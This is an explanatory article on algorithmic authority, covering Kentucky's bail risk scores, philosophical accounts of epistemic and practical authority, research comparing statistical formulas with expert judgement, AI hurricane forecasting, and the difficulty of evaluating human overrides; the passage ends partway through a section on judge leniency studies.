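# Algorithmic authority: when predictions and decisions pass from experts to automated systems

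## What it means to give an algorithm authority

An automated process has algorithmic authority when people accept its output as authoritative without a person vouching for each result. The process can be as simple as a points score added up on a form, or it can be a search ranking, a statistical model or an AI system. Lenders use algorithms to predict default, and courts use them to predict rearrest. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), many people now treat generative AI tools as authorities for tasks such as summarising patient consultations and assessing job applications.

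In high-stakes settings, a person usually still makes the final decision. Much of the research is therefore about how far that person should rely on the algorithm's answer, and who is entitled to decide when the two disagree. Psychologists, statisticians, economists, philosophers and lawyers have each studied parts of this problem, often using the same words for different things.

### A bail hearing in Kentucky

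In August 2018 police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White for possession of cocaine and marijuana, two traffic violations and a gun charge. Judge Megan Thornton could let him wait for his trial at home or keep him in custody unless he paid bail. She set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, and he spent the next 83 days in jail (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*).

A bail hearing involves an inference and a decision. The inference is an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a new offence if released. The decision is what to do given that risk, and it depends on how bad a missed hearing is compared with jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. A defendant can lose a job after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

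Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants' risk since 1976. The version in force from March 2011 to July 2013 assigned points for the answers to twelve questions. Officials classed totals of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges saw only the category. A defendant who had lived in the area for less than a year (2 points), had no verified means of support (1), already had a case pending (7) and had a prior misdemeanor conviction (2) would score 12, a moderate risk. A history of drug or alcohol abuse would add 2 points and make the same person a high risk.

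The risk score does not determine who is released. In the spring of 2011, 90 percent of cases were rated low or moderate risk, yet judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of those cases. That June the state legislature passed a law recommending no money bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The law did not change how the score was calculated, but it attached a recommended action to the result. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes a recommendation as a "normative mapping from predictions to actions" and notes that many different recommendations can fit the same predictions.

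Let *p* be the probability of misconduct if the defendant is released, *M* the harm of that misconduct and *D* the harm of detention, and suppose that detention prevents the misconduct entirely. Release is then the better choice when *p* × *M* is less than *D*, or when *p* is less than *D*/*M*. A judge who thinks detention is a fifth as bad as misconduct should release anyone whose probability of misconduct is below 20 percent, while a judge who thinks it is half as bad should release anyone below 50 percent. If both accept an estimate of 30 percent for the same defendant, they will still disagree about release, and a better estimate will settle the disagreement only if it is below 20 percent or above 50 percent. The law narrows the disagreement because its aim is the lowest bail that secures court appearance and public safety, but someone still has to decide how much security is enough.

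### Knowing better and having the right to decide

An epistemic authority is a source in a better position than you to know about a subject, which gives you special reason to believe its claims. Under the definitions in Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), the advantage has to be substantial, so someone who is right 80 percent of the time isn't normally an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. Authority also holds only for a given person, subject and time, so a doctor whose advice used to be sound stops being your authority when she prescribes 4,000 pills.

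Some philosophers count a source as an authority if the person deferring to it *believes* it is better placed than they are, while others require that it really *is* better placed. Jäger separates the two and reserves the term "recognized" authority for cases where the belief is true. The distinction matters for algorithms because a judge may trust a score that predicts no better than she does, or ignore one that predicts much better. An observer can't tell from her confidence in a score whether it predicts better than she does.

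Philosophers differ on whether something like a points table can be an authority. Jäger allows that people speak of instruments and theories as having authority, but suggests that the authority of persons is more fundamental, because persons made the instruments. Others look only at the role the source plays. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites the philosopher Rico Hauswald for the view that AI can be an authority in this functional sense, since users relate to it much as laypeople relate to human authorities. They know less, can't follow the workings and defer. In *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, the philosopher Michel Croce sets the stricter condition that an authority must have an ongoing relationship with the person who relies on her, because otherwise she can't respond to what that person needs to know. Kentucky's twelve questions would not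 meet that condition. The functional view is more useful for comparing judges with formulas, since it leaves open which of them does better.

An expert has to meet an absolute standard of knowledge in a field, whereas an authority only has to know much more about it than you do. Croce's example is a student who has taken one undergraduate course on Baltic literature. The student is an authority for anyone who knows nothing about the subject, though no one would call the student an expert. Conversely, the football manager José Mourinho is an expert on tactics but may not be an authority for Carlo Ancelotti, who has won the Champions League more often. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies the distinction to machines. An algorithm could therefore be an authority on missed court dates for a newly appointed judge but not for a veteran.

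Philosophers separate theoretical authority, which gives reasons for belief, from practical authority, which gives reasons for action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates the theoretical kind with a doctor's diagnosis and the practical kind with a legislature's 55 mph speed limit. Drivers have a duty to keep to the limit because a legitimate authority set it, even if 60 would have been just as safe. Judge Thornton's order bound White in the same way, however good her guess about him was. Superior knowledge can be a reason to give someone practical authority, as when a town puts its most knowledgeable firefighter in charge of the brigade, but the town still has to make the appointment. A formula that predicts better than every judge in Kentucky has, so far, only theoretical authority, which does not include a right to command.

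Things can influence people without having authority over them. A speed bump forces drivers to slow down, and a roadside display of their speed is meant to persuade them to. *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025) follows the political theorist Hannah Arendt and uses "authority" only for compliance that comes from neither force nor argument. The thesis opens with a Belgian woman who set out on a one-hour drive to Brussels and followed her navigation system to Zagreb. It also describes a tourist who cycled into an Amsterdam motorway tunnel because the navigation showed a bicycle lane there, even though he had noticed the red signs and remembered thinking that he wasn't allowed in. The device had authority over him in the descriptive sense, but it clearly hadn't earned that authority, since he had good reason to doubt it.

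### How the phrase changed its meaning

In October 2006 Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for the idea of smart contracts, wrote about "authoritative automata" on his blog Unenumerated. His first example is the sundial, which a character in a Roman comedy curses because he may no longer eat when he is hungry. Others include cash registers, the Global Positioning System and Google's ranking of web pages. Szabo thought people were wrong to distrust such devices for being impersonal. He argued that strangers have reasons to cheat one another, and an impartial device gives them something neither side can manipulate. In the comments, he added that there were stories of employers who stretched the working hour while they owned the only clock in the factory, and could no longer do so once a few employees carried watches. He used the phrase "algorithmic authorities" almost in passing, when he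 said there was a strong argument for making them open source.

One of Szabo's readers noticed that his examples include both things that inform travellers, such as the North Star, and things that stop them, such as the Berlin Wall. A program that reminds you that interest is due differs in the same way from one that has already paid it.

Later writers quote the definition that Clay Shirky, a writer on the internet and society, gave in a 2009 blog post. *Clay Shirky on trust, Web, algorithms, authority* reproduces his example of deciding whom to believe, in which someone tells you that Khotyn is a small town in Moldova (it is in western Ukraine). You have probably never heard of it, so you ask whether other people or institutions vouch for the speaker, and then whether anyone vouches for *them*. Shirky defines algorithmic authority as the decision to treat as authoritative "an unmanaged process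 of extracting value from diverse, untrustworthy sources", with no human guaranteeing the result.

P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority* reprints the steps by which Shirky thought an algorithm gains authority. A process combines material from unvetted sources, and no manager signs off on the result. The results turn out to be good, so people come to trust them. They then notice that others in their group trust them too, and at that point checking Wikipedia, for example, counts as answering the question for that group. Shirky saw a scale running from sources good enough to settle a bar bet to sources fit for a dissertation defence, and he placed most algorithmic authority at the time closer to the bar-bet end. He also had doubts about the term "algorithmic authority", because Wikipedia "is not algorithmic in the same way PageRank is".

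That doubt was well placed, because both of Shirky's main examples pool the judgements of a large public. PageRank, the formula behind Google's early search results, counts each link someone makes to a page as a vote, and gives more weight to votes from pages that have themselves collected many. On Wikipedia, people edit one another's work and software stores the pages. The Kentucky score, by contrast, fits his definition badly because its inputs are official records and verified facts, and a state backs it. As with PageRank, though, no one vouches for the individual result.

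The law professor Frank Pasquale replied to Shirky in the same debate. He argued in Madisonian's *Assessing Algorithmic Authority* that many questions have no test of accuracy, including which news story matters most. A story at the top of Google News becomes important because so many people read it there, so its importance can't be evidence that the ranking was right. Pasquale also objected to secrecy. People accept the outcomes of markets and elections partly because they can know the rules, such as that the highest bidder wins or the candidate with the most votes does. Google's rules were trade secrets, and they changed so often that a snapshot of them would have revealed little about bias. The bail score mostly meets these objections, because its rules fit on one page and court records show whether a released defendant appeared. But the cut-off still has no test of accuracy, because no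 record shows that "high" risk begins at 14 points.

In *Algorithmic Authority*, the human-computer interaction researchers Lustig and Nardi (2015) then widened the term to cover the legitimate power of algorithms to direct what people do as well as to shape what they take to be true. They surveyed 510 users of Bitcoin, a digital currency that runs on shared software with no bank or government in charge, and interviewed 22. The participants came from Bitcoin forums, so they were enthusiasts, and most preferred code to institutions that they thought had failed them. Even so, most interviewees often spent two to three hours a day reading about Bitcoin or talking to other users, partly for enjoyment and partly to learn whom to trust and how to protect their money.

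One episode in the study shows how far Bitcoin's authority depended on people. Bitcoin's software settles conflicts between rival versions of its transaction record by keeping the longer one. When a new release accepted a block of transactions that the older release didn't recognise, the record split in two. Operators of the large mining pools, which supply the computing power that extends the record, met in an online chat and used their combined majority of that power to force everyone back onto a single version. The community regarded this as legitimate, although in any other circumstances users would have called it an attack.

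By the following year, the conference panel *Algorithmic Authority* (Lustig, Pine and colleagues, 2016) was applying the phrase to systems that curate news feeds, assign drivers to passengers, and hire and fire employees. This broad usage is convenient, but it combines two kinds of authority that the bail case separates. A ranking that shapes what you believe raises different questions from a program that ends your employment, and evidence that a system predicts well bears directly only on the questions about belief.

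### Experts, algorithms and publics

The main candidates for authority over a question such as White's release are an expert, an algorithm and a distributed public. An expert, here the judge, can consider facts the form has no box for, answer follow-up questions and give reasons to the person affected. An algorithm can draw on far more cases than any judge will hear. The Public Safety Assessment, a bail score that more than 40 US counties use, takes its weights from a statistical analysis of 750,000 observations and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A distributed public is a large group of people without a common manager, whose judgements somebody pools by voting, trading, editing or rating. It can bring together knowledge that no single member has, and it is hard to corrupt. In Szabo's example, you ask strangers the time, and a colluding minority can't deceive you as long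 as more than half of them are reliable.

The method of pooling matters. The media scholar Henry Jenkins, whom P2P Foundation quotes alongside Shirky, distinguishes between sites that add up anonymous choices, bloggers who select on behalf of a community, and projects like Wikipedia, where contributors argue over the answer.

In practice the three are rarely separate. The Kentucky score counts past convictions, each of which records an earlier court's decision, and the officials who chose the questions used expert judgement about what matters. An elected legislature gave the line between moderate and high risk its legal consequences. Asking whether "the algorithm" or "the human" should prevail can hide the fact that several people are involved, most of whom did their part long before the hearing.

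### How much to hand over

Delegation means handing a task to another agent or system, and it comes in degrees. Albright describes four, ranging from using no algorithm to letting a rule decide. Separating inference from decision shows what is delegated at each degree.

| Degree of delegation | What the judge receives | Who estimates the risk | Who sets the line for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | The case file | The judge | The judge |
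| Displayed prediction | The file and a risk category | The algorithm, though the judge may disagree | The judge |
| Explicit recommendation | The file, the category and advised action | The algorithm, though the judge may disagree | Whoever wrote the recommendation, though the judge may depart from it |
| Deciding rule | No decision to make | The algorithm | Whoever wrote the rule |

Studies that compare formulas with judges typically compare the top row of the table with the bottom one. Most courts fall between the two, where the boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. Showing a judge the word "moderate" instead of the number 12 already sets a cutoff for her. Judges also may not use a prediction they are shown. Albright estimates that Kentucky judges relied on the risk categories in about 80 percent of cases before the 2011 law.

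Moving from a displayed prediction to a recommendation can change a judge's behaviour a good deal, even though she remains free to decide as she likes. Lawyers have long made a similar distinction between precedents that bind a court and those that are merely persuasive, as Pasquale noted in Madisonian's *Legal and Algorithmic Authority*. Albright finds that the Kentucky recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Shirky had earlier remarked of sources in general that "if you're wrong on good authority, it's not your fault," and Albright similarly suggests that the recommendation had its effect by shifting some of the blame for a bad outcome away from the judge.

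The degree of delegation can vary from one defendant to the next. Under the Kentucky law, a judge received a recommendation of no money bail for a defendant with 13 points but only a high-risk label for a defendant with 14, because the law included no recommendation for high-risk cases.

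## Why simple formulas often predict better than experts

Points tables like Kentucky's go back at least to 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each offender, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, knew of no earlier comparison of this kind.

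The psychologist Paul Meehl posed the general question behind such contests in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether predictions about a patient or a job applicant are more accurate when a person weighs the facts in their head, which he called the clinical method, or when a fixed rule combines them, which he called the statistical method. The facts might include test scores, life history and interview notes. The question concerns only how the facts are combined, because a formula can also use an interviewer's impressions if someone has recorded them as ratings. Meehl found about 20 studies and scored all but one as a tie or a win for the formula. The exception turned out to rest on inflated statistics and should also have counted as a tie.

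### What the comparisons found

Meehl's book alarmed clinicians and prompted decades of further studies. Grove and his colleagues pooled 136 of them, covering diagnoses, parole violations, success in training and bankruptcies of firms. Their rules for comparing the two methods mostly favoured the experts. The formula never had more information than the clinician, and in most studies the clinician had everything the formula used and more. Both methods had to predict the same cases, so the researchers excluded comparisons in which clinicians could skip the difficult ones.

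Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win for either side only if the difference in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, formulas won 64 studies, clinicians won 8, and 64 were ties. The full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent. The clinicians' eight wins had no field or profession in common, so they don't identify a type of case that should go to experts.

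Still, formulas and experts tied in almost half of the studies. Grove and Meehl count these ties in the formula's favor because it usually costs less. That is reasonable when a formula replaces the expert altogether, but less reasonable when an expert still has to interview the person to supply the inputs.

Later reviews looked at narrower fields. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues gathered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, and statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate in the most stringent set of comparisons. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies of hiring and university admissions, measuring accuracy as the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

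| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Job advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts in these studies knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information than the formula used. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. A formula fitted to one group of applicants usually does worse on the next. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes. The expert figure in the last row is based on only 161 students. In one of the studies behind that row, with 38 students, faculty ratings reached 0.74 and the formula 0.54.

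Diagnostic rules and doctors are more evenly matched. In the few studies that compare them directly, the rules rarely outperform doctors' judgement. They differ mainly in how readily they class someone as healthy, so one misses more illness while the other sends more healthy people for tests. Which is better depends on how bad each mistake is, as it does when a judge sets bail.

Kuncel and colleagues argue that experts can predict less well than a formula, even with more information, because people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. An early study that Grove and Meehl describe illustrates the difference. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' college grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and school grades. The counsellors had both of these, along with personality and interest inventories, an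 eight-page form about the student's background, and an interview. They did as well as the equation for female students but worse for male students, for whom the equation explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in college grades.

In the other study, published in 1941, Wittman used a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of its 30 items were impressions that psychiatrists form in an ordinary examination. Its weights came from judgement and earlier research, without statistical fitting. According to figures that Grove and Meehl reprint, the scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 81 percent of 343 patients, while the psychiatric staff were right for about 45 percent. The kind of observations psychiatrists make were clearly useful, but they lost much of their value when the psychiatrists combined them in their heads.

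### Where the expert's accuracy goes

The lens model, which takes its name from an image used by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, makes it possible to measure this loss. A person can't see the outcome directly and has to look at it through a set of cues, as if through a lens. Take a counsellor who predicts first-year grades from test scores, school grades and an interview rating. (Bail is a harder example, because nobody sees what the jailed defendants would have done.) An analyst fits two weighted sums to the same cues. One sum comes as close as possible to the students' actual grades, and the other comes as close as possible to the counsellor's predictions. Five correlations then describe her performance:

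- *rₐ*, achievement, is the correlation between her predictions and the actual grades.
- *Rₑ*, predictability, is the correlation between the actual grades and the sum fitted to them. It is the accuracy of the best linear formula.
- *Rₛ*, consistency, is the correlation between her predictions and the sum fitted to *them*. It equals 1 if she applies the same weights to every student.
- *G*, matching, is the correlation between the two sums. It equals 1 if she gives the cues the right relative weights.
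- *C*, unmodelled knowledge, is the correlation between what the two sums leave over: the part of the grades that the cues don't predict, and the part of her predictions that departs from her own usual rule.

The lens model equation ties them together:

*rₐ* = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √(1 − *Rₑ*²) × √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

If *Rₑ* is 0.70, *Rₛ* is 0.75, *G* is 0.80 and *C* is 0, the counsellor's accuracy is 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75, or 0.42. The weighted sum fitted to her own predictions keeps her imperfect weights but applies them identically every time. Replacing her with it therefore raises *Rₛ* to 1 and accuracy to 0.80 × 0.70, or 0.56. Correcting the weights as well raises accuracy to 0.70. In this example, her inconsistency and poor weighting each lower accuracy by 0.14.

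Defenders of experts might argue that the counsellor's departures from her rule may be her most valuable contribution. She may notice, for example, that one student's poor grades date from a parent's illness. The second half of the equation measures what such departures add to her accuracy. With these numbers, the two square roots multiply to about 0.47, so she needs a *C* of about 0.30 to make up the 0.14 and match the model of herself. Her adjustments to her usual rule must therefore correlate at about 0.30 with the part of students' performance that the cues miss. An occasional good hunch won't be enough if most of her adjustments are arbitrary. To match the best formula, she would need a *C* of about 0.59.

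Measured values of *C* are usually far lower. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80, predictability 0.79 and *C* only 0.05. Models of the judges had an average achievement of 0.64. With those averages, a judge would need a *C* of about 0.35 to match her own model.

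The figure of 0.05 probably understates what experts can add. Many experimental papers reported no value for *C*, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered these as zero. This was reasonable for laboratory tasks with invented data, where judges had no other information to use, but it lowers the average. *C* averaged 0.03 in tasks where the experimenter supplied the cues and 0.13 where people had to find or assess the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people in the second group were using information the investigators had left out. So people do notice useful things that a formula lacks, but on average not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

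Extra information can also make the weighting worse. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more, while consistency didn't vary with the number of cues. An expert who collects twenty facts about a case therefore has more information but will find it harder to weight. This may be why Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the data included an interview.

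### Models of judges and equal weights

A model of an expert's judgements can predict better than the expert, even though it has no information she lacks. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested this with clinicians who used personality test profiles to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. The models generally did better than the clinicians they were based on. Researchers call this bootstrapping, and the lens equation explains why it works. Fitting a weighted sum to many of a person's judgements averages out her lapses of attention and changes of mind, and keeps her usual way of weighing the evidence.

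The gain is modest for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, examined 52 tasks that resembled real decisions and gave the judges no feedback. According to the paper's text, the model was more accurate in 42 tasks, but its table of results shows the model ahead in 35, behind in 11 and level in six. On average the model gained 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with a confidence interval for experts of −0.07 to 0.10. Making an expert consistent therefore may not help much by itself. Formulas with weights fitted to the outcome, like most of those in the hiring studies, have a larger advantage because they also correct the expert's weights.

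But the weights don't have to be very good. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, argued in 1979 that even a formula that gives every cue the same weight will often predict well. If two uncorrelated cues are on a common scale and the ideal formula gives one twice the weight of the other, the equal-weight sum and the ideal sum correlate at 3/√10, or about 0.95. If the ideal formula has an accuracy of 0.70, the equal-weight one has about 0.66, still far above the counsellor's 0.42. The loss is usually smaller when the cues overlap, as test scores and school grades do. Burgess's count of favourable facts was an equal-weight formula, with no weights fitted to data.

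For an unweighted sum to work, the cues must point in the right direction and be on a common scale. Without a common scale, the cue with the widest range dominates the sum. Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did worse than formulas with fitted weights.

Dawes's result leaves experts the important job of choosing the cues and deciding whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. An organisation with too few past cases to fit a formula can take its weights from published research or average the weights that several experts propose. Kuncel and colleagues recommend both. They also answer the objection that a formula goes out of date when a job changes. Predictive power holds up well unless a weight changes sign, which they say has never happened in the literature. If it did, they would have the expert revise the equation and still use the equation to make the predictions.

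### Noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein brought the problem of inconsistency to a wider audience in their 2021 book *Noise*. They define noise as "undesirable variability in judgments of the same problem". An organisation can measure it by asking several professionals to judge the same cases independently and checking how much their judgments differ. It doesn't need to know the right answers, so it can do this even where outcomes take years to appear.

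When underwriters at an insurance company set premiums for the same five invented customers, the median difference between two underwriters' premiums was 55 percent of the average of the two. Most executives there had expected about a fifth of that. A 55 percent difference means that if one underwriter asks for $10,000, another asks for $17,600.

Noise matters as much as bias for overall accuracy. Bias is the average mistake, and noise is the standard deviation of the mistakes around that average. Mean squared error, the average of the squared mistakes, equals bias² plus noise². Suppose premiums are $3,000 too high on average, with a standard deviation of $4,000 around that average. In thousands of dollars, the mean squared error is 9 + 16, or 25. Eliminating the noise would cut it by 64 percent, even though premiums would still be $3,000 too high on average.

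Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise further, into three kinds. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher overall than others. Judges also differ over which cases deserve harshness, and the same judge may treat identical cases differently on different days. The lens equation captures inconsistency within one person's judgements but misses level noise, because a correlation doesn't change if a judge adds ten points to every score. Studies that report a separate correlation for each expert therefore understate the error from relying on many experts, as in a court system, where a defendant's chances depend partly on which judge is sitting that day.

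A formula has no noise, since the same inputs always produce the same output, but it can still be inaccurate. A formula that rated every defendant a moderate risk would have no noise, but it would be useless because it wouldn't distinguish high-risk defendants from low-risk ones.

### Broken legs and skilled intuition

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for letting a person depart from a formula. Suppose a formula that is right nine times out of ten predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast should ignore the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs. No formula will ever account for every such fact, but a person can often recognise one at once.

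Meehl also warned that people see exceptions like the broken leg far too often. His example is persuasive because the fact is indisputable, rare, and almost certain to keep the professor at home. A clinician's sense that a patient is different is none of these things. Overruling the formula helps only people who can tell a real exception from an ordinary case. Suppose the formula is right on 90 of 100 Fridays, and a visible broken leg explains two of its ten mistakes. Someone who overrules it only on those two evenings will be right 92 times. If she also overrules it on ten other evenings that seem special to her, she will reverse about nine correct predictions and fix about one mistake, leaving her with about 84 correct.

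In 2009 Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, wrote a paper on when to trust an expert's intuition with Gary Klein, who studied how fire commanders and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players largely meet these conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. Kahneman and Klein added that an expert's confidence is no evidence that the conditions hold.

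Research on therapists fits this account. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* pooled 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that training and experience improved accuracy by only 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average experienced clinician is more accurate than about 55 percent of inexperienced ones. Therapists often don't learn how a patient fared after treatment ended, whereas meteorologists learn the next day whether a forecast was right. In the four temperature and rainfall tasks that Kaufmann and Wittmann include, a model of the forecaster did no better than the forecaster. Those tasks involved only four forecasters, two of them students, so the result is weak evidence.

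Karelaia and Hogarth's results complicate both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. People were no more consistent, and no better at weighting cues, in predictable environments than in unpredictable ones. They were more accurate in predictable environments because the cues predicted the outcome better, which would help a formula just as much. The most effective feedback was information about how the cues relate to the outcome, and learning only each result helped less. The conditions can therefore help you judge when an expert is likely to be good, but not whether she will be better than a formula.

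In some fields neither formulas nor experts predict well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the children were 15, including school grades and eviction. They had data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected since the children's birth. The best entries explained about 20 percent of the variation in grades and material hardship and about 5 percent (a correlation of about 0.22) in the other four outcomes. They barely improved on a simple regression with four variables. The Challenge didn't test social workers' predictions, but anyone working from the same facts would have had little useful information to combine. In such cases it may be more useful to ask whether to base a decision on a prediction at all.

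### Hurricane forecasting

Hurricane forecasters meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than most experts, so if any experts can predict as well as algorithms, these forecasters should. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center issue official forecasts of each storm's track and strength up to five days ahead, and within the week they can see how far off they were.

Official forecasts of storms' paths are now less accurate than those of Google DeepMind's AI model. In results through September 6, 2026 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the model was more accurate by as much as 30 percent at five days, according to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). It had also finished first in the Atlantic in 2025, with the official forecast second, according to Local 10's *AI weather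 models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

DeepMind's storm model is a neural network rather than a simple formula. It learns patterns from a vast record of past weather, whereas conventional models calculate a storm's path from the physics of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In terms of the lens model, Burgess's count predicted better than people did because they combined the cues badly. A neural network can also find patterns in the same data that any linear formula would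 miss.

This comparison also differs from Meehl's because the forecasters can see the algorithm's answer. The Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its blended guidance in 2026, so the official forecast was less accurate than one of the models it drew on. Part of the gap is deliberate. Models can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, but officials planning an evacuation need a stable forecast, so the specialists change theirs gradually and accept some loss of accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had smaller errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around at first. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

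Models and human forecasters are more closely matched on storm strength. DeepMind's model was only about as accurate as the official forecasts, according to Local 10, and the European weather centre's AI model, which had been excellent at predicting storm tracks in 2025, predicted strength less accurately than a guess from past averages. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, explains that predicting strength takes much finer detail than global weather records contain, and that direct observations are sparse over the open ocean, where much of a storm's development happens. The best forecasts of strength in 2026 came from a program called HCCA, which blends the leading models by formula and corrects their biases as it goes. The specialists also blend models, but they use their own judgement and were less accurate, which is consistent with Meehl's findings.

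People still issue the forecasts. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, says one reason is that an algorithm doesn't analyze live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Such data could give a specialist the kind of knowledge that *C* measures. When forecasting storm tracks, though, the specialists had both that information and DeepMind's forecasts, and their forecasts still had larger errors than DeepMind's.

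## Whether experts improve on an algorithm when they override it

An override is a final decision that departs from an algorithm's recommendation. The argument for allowing overrides is that an expert may know something the algorithm doesn't use. Testing this means comparing what happened with what would have happened under the algorithm, but much of the evidence about the latter is usually missing. When a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm recommends releasing, for example, the judge never learns whether the defendant would have skipped court. Hurricane forecasters do get this feedback, because the storm's path shows within days whether they were wise to depart from a model's track.

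### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge and an algorithm consider the same 100 defendants, and each would release 80 of them.

| Algorithm's advice | Judge's decision | Defendants | Later misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 70 | 7 |
| Release | Detain | 10 | Unknown |
| Detain | Release | 10 | 3 |
| Detain | Detain | 10 | Unknown |

Of the 80 people the judge released, 10 missed court or committed a new offence, a rate of 12.5 percent. The algorithm would also have released 80 people, including 10 she jailed against its advice. Court records can't show how many of those 10 would have misbehaved if released, because she jailed them. If three would have, the algorithm's rate is also 12.5 percent and her overrides made no difference. If only one would have, its rate is 10 percent and her overrides did harm. If five would have, its rate is 15 percent and her overrides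 helped.

This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes (the "labels") exist only for cases where an earlier decision allowed them to occur. Assuming that the 10 would have had the same 10 percent misconduct rate as the 70 who had the same advice means assuming that the judge had no good reason to single out the 10, which is the point in dispute.

The problem also limits what experts can learn. McKay points out that a lender or a judge can see a mistake only after choosing the lenient option. Nobody discovers that a rejected borrower would have repaid, and a judge could jail harmless people for her whole career without finding out.

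Even when an outcome is on record, it may be the wrong one for judging an override. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted health costs as a proxy target, a measurable stand-in for health needs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients flagged for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. If a doctor had overridden the algorithm to enrol a very sick patient with low expected costs, an evaluation based on costs would have counted her decision as an error, even though she was right about the patient's needs. Bail research has a related weakness because it measures new crime by new arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

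In other fields, the recorded truth is itself an expert's opinion. In a 2021 study, Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf watched managers at a major US hospital evaluate five AI tools. All five had scored well against "ground truth" labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the managers tried them. The labels recorded the experts' conclusions but not how doctors deal with uncertainty in practice. If a radiologist disagrees with a tool trained on other radiologists' labels, counting the disagreement as her mistake assumes that the others were right.

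### Borrowing outcomes from lenient judges

Bail data don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases more or less by chance, so that a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge releases 80. A researcher can use the algorithm to remove the 10 defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90. That leaves 80, the same number as the strict judge released, and their outcomes are on record because the lenient judge released them all. If 12 of the strict judge's 80 misbehaved but only 9 of the algorithm's 80 did, the algorithm chose the 10 extra detentions better than the strict judge did.

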